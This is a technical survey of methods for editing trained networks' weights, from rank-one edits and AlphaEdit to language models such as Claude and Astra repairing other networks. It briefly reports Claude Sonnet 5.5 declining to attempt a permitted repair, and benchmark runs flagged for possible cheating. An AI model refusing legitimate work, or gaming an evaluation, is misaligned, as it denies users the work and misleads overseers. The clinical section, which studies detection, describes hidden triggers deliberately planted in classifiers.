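For a small example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity, so that the layer outputs its two input features unchanged. Suppose we want the key (1, 1) to give (1, 2) instead. The gap is (0, 1) and $k^\top k$ is 2, so the edit adds 0.5 to both weights in the second row. The rows of $W'$ are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5). The key (1, −1) still gives (1, −1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. The key (1, 0) is not at right angles to it, so its output changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5).

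In general, the edit changes the output for another key $q$ by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

When $C$ is the identity, this fraction also determines how a gradient step on one input affects another in the last layer. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between keys with either method.

A better $C$ moves the interference to keys that matter less. Suppose nine of ten preserved keys are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 1). Then $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the second row of $W'$ becomes (0.1, 1.9). The common key now gives (1, 0.1), much closer to its old value of (1, 0). The rare key gives (0, 1.9) instead of (0, 1). The total squared change over the ten keys is 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the first edit.

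In the last layer, the values are logits. In the earlier example of a dog picture with the features (1, 2), the dog logit had to rise by 0.3. With $C$ as the identity, the formula raises the two dog weights by 0.06 and 0.12, which is the change with the smallest sum of squares. The smallest total change raised only the second weight, by 0.15. *SALVE* (2025) applies the same formula to the last layer of a ResNet-18 to suppress a class by setting that class's desired logit to a large negative value such as −10.

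### Making a classifier treat snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used rank-one edits to make a network treat one visual concept as another. One of their edits taught VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, to recognise vehicles on snowy roads:

1. They took an ordinary picture of a police van and marked the road.
2. They made a copy in which snow texture covered the road.
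3. They ran the copy through the network and recorded the features entering a chosen layer at the snowy positions. These became the keys.
4. They ran the original picture through the network and recorded the features leaving that layer at the same positions. These became the values.
5. They computed a rank-one change that maps the keys to the values as closely as possible. Where the layer contained a nonlinear step, they kept the direction $C^{-1}k$ and searched for $\Lambda$.

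The procedure uses no class labels. Its only example was one altered picture of a police van, yet the edit reduced errors in several classes on real photographs of vehicles in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On 246 ordinary test pictures that contain snow, the edit lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three pictures.

A second edit was made to CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. A paper label reading "iPod" made it classify household objects as iPods. Mapping the features of the word to those of a blank area corrected all these errors in the test. Fine-tuning corrected many of them, but only with certain settings, and it also did damage elsewhere. For example, the model sometimes learned to associate the word "iPod" with the class of the training picture.

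For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues automatically altered objects and backgrounds in existing pictures, for instance by giving cars wooden wheels. They edited the network with a few examples from one class, then measured errors on other classes with the same alteration. Editing with three examples often reduced these errors by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class the examples came from but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

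The test used more data than the small number of examples suggests. For each alteration, the researchers chose the layer and other settings using a validation set of altered pictures, which included the other classes. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an owner with one example could not do this.

Someone also has to decide that the network should ignore the difference between the two concepts. For the squirrel at a feeder, an engineer could map the feeder's features to those of an empty background. This would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove evidence that helps the network recognise real hummingbirds.

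### Where to edit a vision transformer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, object that an owner often doesn't know which concept caused an error, where it is in the picture or what should replace it. They looked for an editing location that works without this knowledge. They took 100 pictures of volleyball that a 12-block vision transformer had classified as basketball, and fine-tuned different groups of three consecutive blocks on one picture at a time. Changing the feed-forward layers of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar pictures and preserving other answers. Changing the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture, did more damage.

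They then trained a second network to choose which weights in those three blocks to fine-tune for each picture. They tested the method on 2,354 photographs, 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated pictures with stage lighting. To measure locality, they used 2,071 pictures on which the original network was nearly undecided, because easy pictures rarely change class and would make the damage to other predictions look smaller.

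Nearly every method could correct the classification of a single picture. The methods differed in how well they corrected similar pictures without affecting unrelated ones, and the learned selection achieved the best trade-off. Its advantage over a random selection was large only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the network's parameters. ROME, the language-model version of the rank-one edit, generalised poorly, but this may be partly because the researchers applied it to the last block, outside the range they had found best.

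Another approach, in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), changes how a network treats a whole class by adding, subtracting or scaling a vector that represents the class.

### Editors trained in advance

A rank-one edit needs no preparation beyond estimating $C$. Learned editors do most of their computation before any error appears. In Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues train the network itself so that it performs its normal task well and a few gradient steps can correct an error without changing other answers. They tested the method on image classification and machine translation.

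According to *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), this preparation can't guarantee that the network's predictions will stay the same, even before the first correction. It also has to be repeated for every network. That paper's own method, MEND, trains a separate network to produce edits instead of preparing the original. As *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) explains, MEND converts the loss gradient for an error into a weight change in a single pass. It learns this from many practice edits, with a penalty for changing the answers to unrelated inputs.

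This makes each later correction fast, but the editor may do badly on errors unlike those it practised on. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' tests, MEND's edits to correct errors on natural photographs often changed unrelated answers, and its edits generalised poorly on generated images. A language model can also edit another network, as in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026).

### From pictures to facts

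*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the rank-one edit to language models with a method called ROME. Suppose the engineer wants a model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. The key is the list of features that enters the second half of a middle feed-forward layer at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several random texts placed before the name. Gradient steps then find a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the tower as little as possible. The formula writes this value into the layer, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia text. On a standard set of questions, ROME inserted 99.8% of the requested answers. Its successor, MEMIT (2023), inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

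Later tests showed that such scores depend heavily on how researchers question the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three existing datasets and edited models only on questions the models had answered wrongly. Six editors corrected an average of 38.5% of these answers in Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas earlier evaluation methods had suggested roughly 96%.

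The usual tests had supplied the correct answer while the model was producing it. For the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", they gave the model "Wilhelm" and checked whether it continued with "Conrad", even if it would have started with another name. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions:

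| Test conditions, each added to the ones above | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as in the edit, correct words supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
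| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

The largest drop for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning came from letting the model end its own output. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it or added false statements. An image classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, so it can't fail this way. But adding instructions has a direct counterpart in classifiers, because a new photograph of the same object also changes the key.

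GRACE stores edits outside the original weights and applies one only when an input's features closely match a stored key. It works much like a table of exceptions, which explains why a few words of instruction were enough to make it fail.

Computing an edit from several versions of the prompt, as ROME does with its random preceding texts, can make the edit less dependent on wording. The editor RoSE, from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), is designed to keep edits working when the prompt contains instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it outperformed the methods it was compared with for up to 20 successive edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but the score fell to 59.2% after 40 edits.

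### Facts that depend on the edited one

An edit may also leave related facts unchanged. ROME's key represents the Space Needle. A question about which towers stand in Paris produces a different key at the layer, so the edit affects the answer only as far as the two keys overlap. The formula also doesn't ensure that the model draws inferences from the edit, such as that a tower in Paris is also in France.

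Researchers call success on such questions portability. Yang, Sun and colleagues excluded it because it tests reasoning, so their scores are low even without counting these failures. An engineer can write each consequence into the model as a separate edit, but this requires many more edits. The alternative is to put the corrected fact into the prompt and let the model reason from it. Yang, Sun and colleagues did not test this, though they acknowledge that it may work better for answering questions. Missed consequences are less of a problem for classifiers, because correcting the class of one photograph rarely implies anything about the class of another.

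### How successive edits interfere

The two-feature example shows how one edit can undo another. After the first edit, the key (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5). A second edit that restores that key's original value changes the second row of the weights from (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 1.5). The key (1, 1) then gives (1, 1.5) instead of the required (1, 2), so the second edit undoes half of the first. Solving for both requirements together gives the row (0, 2), which meets both exactly.

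Losses accumulate over many edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another to each of three language models. With fine-tuning, the models still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average, compared with an average of about 3% for the other five methods. Most methods also badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved those answers perfectly, but retained only about 2% of the corrections.

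The weights also grow. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that thousands of MEMIT edits increased the overall size of the edited weight tables in Llama-3-8B more than tenfold, while neighbouring layers stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, a later method, the edited tables roughly doubled in size.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect existing knowledge. The original formula keeps interference with the preserved keys small, whereas AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on them. If the columns of $K_0$ are the preserved keys, it computes a table $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and multiplies every change $\Delta$ by it. The preserved values then stay the same whatever $\Delta$ is:

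$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

In the two-feature example, preserving (1, 0) leaves only the direction (0, 1) free. To make (1, 1) give (1, 2), the edit changes the second row to (0, 2), and (1, 0) keeps exactly the same value. If the engineer also wanted to preserve (0, 1), no direction would be free and the edit would be impossible. With real data, the preserved keys may use almost every direction a little, so the software counts a direction as free if those keys barely use it, which makes the protection approximate.

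AlphaEdit chooses $\Delta$ by minimising

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the new keys and values, $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. Earlier edits therefore have weaker protection than the original knowledge, because the method only penalises interference with them.

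### Testing AlphaEdit beyond its original range

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the success rate, followed by the score on questions about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

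| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% / 89.5% | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% / 83.4% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% / 78.1% | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% / 87.1% | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |

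The results at 2,000 edits match those in the original paper. They also show a limit of the guarantee, since answers about similar subjects had already worsened. Those subjects' keys can overlap with the edited keys without being among the preserved ones.

At 5,000 edits, every score is close to 50%, the score expected from choosing between the two answers at random. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, because the model would have had to regain thousands of facts that it seemed to have lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the evaluation is at fault. Llama-3-8B, at least, also declined on separate tests of general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell which requests to refuse declined sharply after about 5,000.

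Success also depended on the model's design. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2, possibly because that model rescales the edited layer's output before passing it on. It also failed on Phi-3, although the test could barely distinguish right from wrong answers on that model even before editing. Edited models often produced incoherent text even when they scored well. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the published software caused this.

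### The same projection in medical classifiers

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaEdit to vision transformers that classify medical images. For each error, it uses causal tracing to choose three layers, and it computes $P$ from 500 training images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of listed errors corrected.

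| Task (number of test images) | Retraining on all data | Fine-tuning on the errors | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (3,421) | −0.29; 14 of 14 | −0.94; 14 of 14 | −0.36; 14 of 14 |
| Skin lesions (2,005) | −0.30; 93 of 93 | −4.04; 93 of 93 | −1.00; 92 of 93 |
| Abdominal organs (17,778) | +0.03; 3 of 3 | −0.03; 3 of 3 | +0.23; 3 of 3 |
| Retina (400) | +1.50; 38 of 38 | −3.50; 38 of 38 | −0.50; 38 of 38 |
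| Liver fibrosis, stages 1–3 or 4 (141) | −11.35; 10 of 11 | −29.8; 11 of 11 | −5.68; 11 of 11 |
| Liver fibrosis, stage 1 or 2–4 (141) | −1.42; 4 of 8 | −56.74; 8 of 8 | −4.25; 8 of 8 |

X-Edit corrected all but one of the 167 errors and did far less damage than fine-tuning. But fine-tuning used only the errors, while X-Edit also used information about 500 correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning with replay would have worked. Retraining preserved more accuracy than X-Edit on four of the six tasks, though on one of those it corrected only half of the errors. The liver results come from very few images, so each image accounts for 0.7 percentage points.

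The guarantee also covers only the class token in each of the 500 images, which is less than the six test sets might suggest. The class token is a list of features that the transformer uses for its final answer. The edited weights also process the features of each image patch, so the edit can change those features, and later attention layers can carry the change into the class token.

### Editors designed for long sequences

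Some learned editors rescale each new gradient using the average and spread of all the gradients so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this technique in *More Edits, More Stable*, over sequences of 20,000 edits to a version of Llama-3-8B. Performance collapsed without the rescaling. With it, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better when the first half had been made than when it was skipped, because the earlier edits had improved the estimates of the average and spread. The paper's proof of stability assumes that the gradients' distribution changes less and less as editing continues. The researchers could not check this directly, but the running estimates behaved as they would if the assumption were true.

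*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced one of these editors, RLEdit, and reported stable performance beyond 10,000 edits. In later tests, another team found low success rates and a sharp loss of general ability beyond 20,000 edits.

Storing edits outside the original weights keeps performance stable more reliably as edits accumulate. In the tests of *UniEdit* (2025), GRACE's performance hardly changed with more edits, but on reworded and related questions it did no better than the unedited model. SERAC, which learns from practice edits when to apply a stored correction, was also stable and generalised much better.

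### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Many editing studies had dismissed fine-tuning as a weak alternative. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, found that accuracy fell almost to zero after 50 to 100 successive updates with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. AlphaEdit was the most stable method in that test.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the training order. In editing studies, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on each fact until the model had learned it, and never returned to earlier facts. Ordinary training goes through all the facts repeatedly. In the two-feature example, repeating the two conflicting edits in turn halves the remaining error each time, so the weights approach the row (0, 2), which satisfies both.

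Changing only the order raised one fine-tuning method's success rate on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Training on several facts per step then reduced the damage to general ability. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Llama-3-8B in 160 different places. The model could learn the new facts in almost any of them, which agrees with the earlier finding that tracing a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The places differed more in how well the edits generalised and how much other ability survived.

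The team then compared its version of fine-tuning, LocFT-BF, with specialised editing methods on 3,000 facts. The models had to produce complete answers without help. Each cell gives the success rates on the edited questions and on rephrased questions, followed by the average score on five general tests.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – / – / 57.3% | – / – / 44.8% | – / – / 58.5% |
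| AlphaEdit | 64.5% / 40.6% / 54.7% | 3.3% / 3.0% / 15.1% | 2.7% / 2.3% / 16.3% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% / 59.4% / 57.4% | 26.1% / 19.5% / 21.3% | 54.6% / 47.6% / 60.7% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% / 22.7% / 55.9% | 40.4% / 23.4% / 44.2% | 40.1% / 19.8% / 59.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% / 75.8% / 57.0% | 98.9% / 49.6% / 42.7% | 98.9% / 74.4% / 59.1% |

LocFT-BF also took about 0.3 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 12 seconds for AlphaEdit. When it inserted 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B, its success rate was 99.8%, and 57.6% on rephrased questions. The model's general score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already found that slightly modified fine-tuning could match or beat specialised editors when inserting many facts at once.

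Specialised editors still did better in some cases. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 40.9% of the reworded prompts correctly after editing with MEMIT, compared with 11.8% after LocFT-BF. Yang, Tang and colleagues report that training on varied prompts, as MEMIT does, closes this gap.

In the comparison, fine-tuning also had access to every edit throughout the run, whereas the specialised editors had to handle them in sequence. An owner who has kept a list of past corrections can do the same by adding new errors to the list and fine-tuning on all of it at intervals. Someone who has to apply each correction immediately would need a new run every time, although at these speeds a run on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes.

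LocFT-BF lowered Llama-3-8B's average general score by only 0.2 points on this dataset, but that average leaves the number of negative flips unknown.

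## Language models that edit another network's weights

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model decides what to change in another network. It reads the network's weights as text, works out what some of the units compute, and writes new values without gradient training. In every direct edit described so far, an engineer chose a procedure and software carried it out. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the term, with experiments on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

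One test involved a network that drives a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump off a ramp, but the network drove straight into the ramp, stalled, and failed all 256 attempts. Astra received the 171,664 weights and changed 6,073 of them (3.5%) in a single reply, without tools. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the measurement is solid but covers one task and one edit.

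Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran a similar test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the mountain-car problem, a car has to swing back and forth to gather enough speed to leave a valley, but the network always pushed right and never got out. Claude tried five separate times to repair the network, and each edited version succeeded in at least 99.9% of 1,024 runs. Every edit turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of motion, usually $\tanh(1000v)$ for a velocity $v$, and made the car push in that direction, which is the textbook solution. Four of the five edits disconnected the other trained units entirely. Kundu calls the edits grafted controllers rather than repairs.

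In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that Astra also writes new networks by designing a program and translating it into weights. Two language models translated one of its game-playing networks back into code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The approach works much less well when there is no short program to translate. Astra's classifiers for handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape. Even comparing each picture with the average image of each digit was right 82.0% of the time. A language model should therefore be best at repairing a classifier when someone can write down the missing behaviour as a rule.

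### Repairing clinical networks

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, by Nusrat and Nusrat, tests that case. Each network takes eight numbers that describe a request for a radiotherapy plan and assigns it to one of two classes: automated planning, or escalation to a physicist and physician. A written protocol requires escalation if any of four rules applies:

- Cap rule: the dose requested for the target, the region under treatment, exceeds the maximum allowed there.
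- Jawbone rule: more than 0.1 cubic centimetres of jawbone would have to receive the target's dose, and that dose exceeds the jawbone's limit.
- Cord rule: the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- Missing-structure rule: the request names a structure that is absent from the patient's data.

The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and 433 parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws through the training data. For example, in some training sets the cord rule applied only when the missing-structure rule did too, so a network could fit all its data while ignoring the cord. Other networks learned a cord threshold that was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. A third group learned a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

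Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, but no data, tools or way to run code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would correct it. It identified the flaw in 16 of 18 flawed networks (95% interval 67 to 97%) and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of these repairs changed no correct decision among about 420,000 test requests. The table gives the results for three networks of each kind.

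| Planted flaw | Flaw found | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 / 3 / 39 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Jawbone rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 21 / 24 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cord rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Missing-structure rule often ignored | 3 of 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 18 / 0 |
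| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1,181 / 0 / 0 |
| None | – | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2,018 |

The shifted thresholds were the easiest to see in the weights. Suppose a hidden unit has weight $w$ on the lowest cord dose that the anatomy allows, weight $-w$ on the cord limit, and constant $b$. The network divides doses by 10, so the unit switches on when the lowest dose exceeds the limit by $-10b/w$ gray. With $w = 2$ and $b = -0.5$, this threshold is 2.5 gray. Changing $b$ to 0 moves it to 0, as the protocol requires. Claude calculated these thresholds and repaired the networks by changing the constants of one to three units.

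### One repair, unit by unit

An ignored rule takes more work, because the network may have no unit that computes it. In a pilot test, one network sent every request to automated planning if only the jawbone rule applied. Claude changed 22 of its parameters and built the missing check from three units that the network hardly used:

1. A first-layer unit that was almost never active now reads only two inputs. Claude rewrote their weights and the unit's constant, and set the other six weights to zero.
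2. A second unit in the same layer got the same treatment, with two inputs of its own.
3. A second-layer unit that had never been active now reads these two units. It switches on only when both conditions of the rule hold.
4. A new weight from this unit to the output pushes the score above zero, which means escalation.

Each condition needs only two inputs. One condition compares the target's dose with the jawbone's limit. The other depends on the target's volume and how much of it is jawbone, because at most 5% of the target may receive less than the full dose.

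Some invented weights show how three units can check both conditions. Let $c$ be the target's dose, $l$ the jawbone's limit and $f$ the volume of jawbone that has to receive the target's dose. The units compute

$$u_1 = \max(0,\, l - c), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\, 0.1 - f),$$
$$g = \max(0,\, 1 - 10u_1 - 100u_2).$$

For a request with a dose of 66.5 gray, a limit of 53.1 gray and 7.8 cubic centimetres of affected jawbone, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 0, so $g$ is 1 and the network escalates. If the limit were 70 gray, $u_1$ would be 3.5 and $g$ would be 0. If no jawbone were affected, $u_2$ would be 0.1 and $g$ would also be 0. In either case, the new check would add nothing to the score, and the rest of the network would determine the result as before.

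After the real edit, the network escalated every test request to which only the jawbone rule applied, and none of 16,000 other decisions changed. Gradient training could not reproduce this repair when Nusrat and Nusrat restricted it to the units that Claude had edited. Those units were nearly inactive, and a ReLU unit has a gradient of zero when it is off, so they learned nothing. When active units were trained instead, the best run corrected 78% of the errors but changed at least 128 other decisions.

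### Overflow in 16-bit arithmetic

A check like this needs large weights to switch sharply at its threshold, and some of Claude's weights were as large as 20 million. Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, but the largest finite number in the usual 16-bit format is 65,504. A larger weight becomes infinite. If an infinite weight is multiplied by a unit's output of zero, the product is undefined, and so is every sum that includes it.

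This happened in two of the three main jawbone repairs, two of the four pilot repairs, and both repairs of the largest networks, which had 4,801 parameters. The score became undefined for every request. An undefined number does not count as greater than zero, so the networks sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist's review. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of requests that needed no escalation. After a cap repair with weights of 50,000, which the format can store, accuracy still fell to 78.5%, presumably because some of the sums were too large.

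The same edits had passed all the earlier tests, so an owner has to test a repair with the arithmetic that the deployed system uses.

### False alarms and missed triggers

Claude was less reliable when a network had no flaw. Of five healthy networks across the pilot and the main test, it cleared two without prompting. It cleared a third only after its time ran out and the researchers asked for an immediate answer, and it called that answer tentative. It never reached a verdict on the fourth. For the fifth, it reported a flaw that did not exist, and its two-parameter edit turned 2,018 correct decisions into errors. Claude's safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, so the test may understate what the model can do.

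Claude found one of the three hidden triggers. In another of these networks, it reported a problem with the jawbone rule instead, and changing one parameter broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests the network should have escalated. Claude also missed an accidental flaw. The four flawed pilot networks failed to escalate about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, and Claude repaired the jawbone rule without mentioning these failures.

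### Comparison with testing and fine-tuning

Ordinary testing found the flaws faster than reading the weights did. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the protocol as code and compared its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 requests. This separated all 18 flawed networks from the healthy ones in 0.4 seconds. Claude also tested networks without seeing their weights, using at most 150 requests of its own choice on each. It found one of the three hidden triggers and all five of the other flaws, though it tried only one network for each of those five. Each test took two to three minutes, while reading the weights took 15 to 26 minutes for each network with the jawbone flaw.

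Fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled by the protocol's code also repaired every network, including the three with triggers. The researchers ran it five times per network with each of two settings.

| Method | Flawed networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | 16 of 18 | median 3 | none in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning with the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432–433 | median 3, at most 114 |
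| Fine-tuning at a constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378–431 | median 32, at most 2,538 |
| Script that was told which rule had failed | 18 of 18 | – | none in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the others |

Fine-tuning with the original schedule took about three seconds and did little damage, so it is the easier remedy for an owner who can generate correct labels. Claude's edits required no labelled examples, and a physicist can read a change to three parameters and check it by hand. But anyone with a protocol this exact could label any number of requests, and for networks this small, the methods that prove a rule for a whole region of inputs would probably do better still.

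### Image classifiers

Photographs are harder because no protocol describes them, and the networks that classify them are larger. In Kundu's tests, each weight took between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens as text, so SqueezeNet's 727,626 parameters would take roughly 2 to 3 million tokens. Urban therefore used a much smaller classifier, with 20,280 weights, for *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026). The classifier labeled 81.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Storing each weight in 4 bits, as a whole number from −7 to 7 times a shared scale, lowered its accuracy to 60.4%.

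Claude Opus 5.5 received both versions as text, in 11 parts, and was told that the accuracy had dropped. It raised the accuracy of the 4-bit network to 77.95% by changing 1,364 weights. Most of the network's weights belong to groups of nine, and each group combines a 3-by-3 square of neighbouring values. Neighbouring values in a picture are usually similar, so a group's output depends mainly on the sum of its weights. Suppose the rounding errors in one group add up to 0.9, and one of its weights was rounded up from 2.55 to 3. Rounding that weight down to 2 instead changes the total error to −0.1. The weight is now less accurate, but the group responds almost correctly to a smooth area of the picture.

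A short script that applies this rule reached 77.8% in milliseconds, and 96% of Claude's changes matched the script's. AdaRound, an existing method that uses 1,024 images to learn how to round weights, reached 80.7%. Claude found the rule by itself, but only when it had evidence that something was wrong. When Urban gave it the original weights and asked only for a 4-bit version, the result scored 60.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, declined to change anything in the 11-part test.

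The 4-bit network had lost accuracy on all kinds of pictures, so its repair is weak evidence about correcting particular misclassifications. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* describes a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz that is closer to that task. Language models edited image classifiers on request, for instance to stop a classifier from confusing two classes. Nearly all the edits were rank-one changes to the final layer, the form that Bau and colleagues' formula gives, and they lowered accuracy by three to four points.

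### A language model that repeated itself

Takehi and colleagues' most widely discussed result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra, which could run code and test its edits on practice problems, traced the repetition to one direction in the outputs of two layers. It removed that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

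Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude, and the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. However, Claude had edited the output of the model instead of the two layers. One of its changes multiplied every logit by the same number $s$. A language model picks each word at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the word's logit and the temperature $T$ is a setting that the user chooses. Multiplying the logits by $s$ gives

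$$e^{sz/T} = e^{z/(T/s)},$$

which is the same as changing the temperature from $T$ to $T/s$. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, an $s$ of 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1. The choice of words becomes more random, which helps the model to escape a loop.

This change alone raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the full gain. The unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1, so a user could have gotten most of this improvement by changing the temperature. The rest of the full gain came from edits to the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Scaling can't improve a classifier that always picks the highest logit, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is highest.

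Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself. The edits to Qwen removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical ability. A classifier may have a similar limit. If its hidden features already distinguish squirrels from hummingbirds, an edit can make the last layer use them. Otherwise, a language model would have to write a squirrel detector from scratch, and Astra's digit classifiers suggest the detector would be poor.

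In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), Barry shows that Astra had spent most of its search solving a linear program by trial and error. Astra took about eight hours to choose which weights to change and by how much. A solver stopped the repetition in a couple of runs of about a minute each, and changed an eighth as many weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a skilled researcher could have made the same repair, and that ordinary training is still the better way to change a network. The comparisons with fine-tuning and scripts support the claim about training for the networks tested so far. But Urban and Barry wrote their programs after a language model had shown them what to compute, and a language model can look for a flaw without knowing its type in advance.

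### Benchmarks

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on up to 42 tasks that involved editing networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. The models could run code to analyse the weights, but they could not train the networks and could run them only within a strict limit. A score of 1 means that the edit achieved everything possible without damaging the network's other abilities. A ten-point drop on separate tests of those abilities lowers the score by 20%.

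| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

No model came close to matching gradient-fitted repairs when the network being edited was a language model. That comparison favours gradients, since many of the reference solutions used data that the editing models did not have. The scores are also lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.

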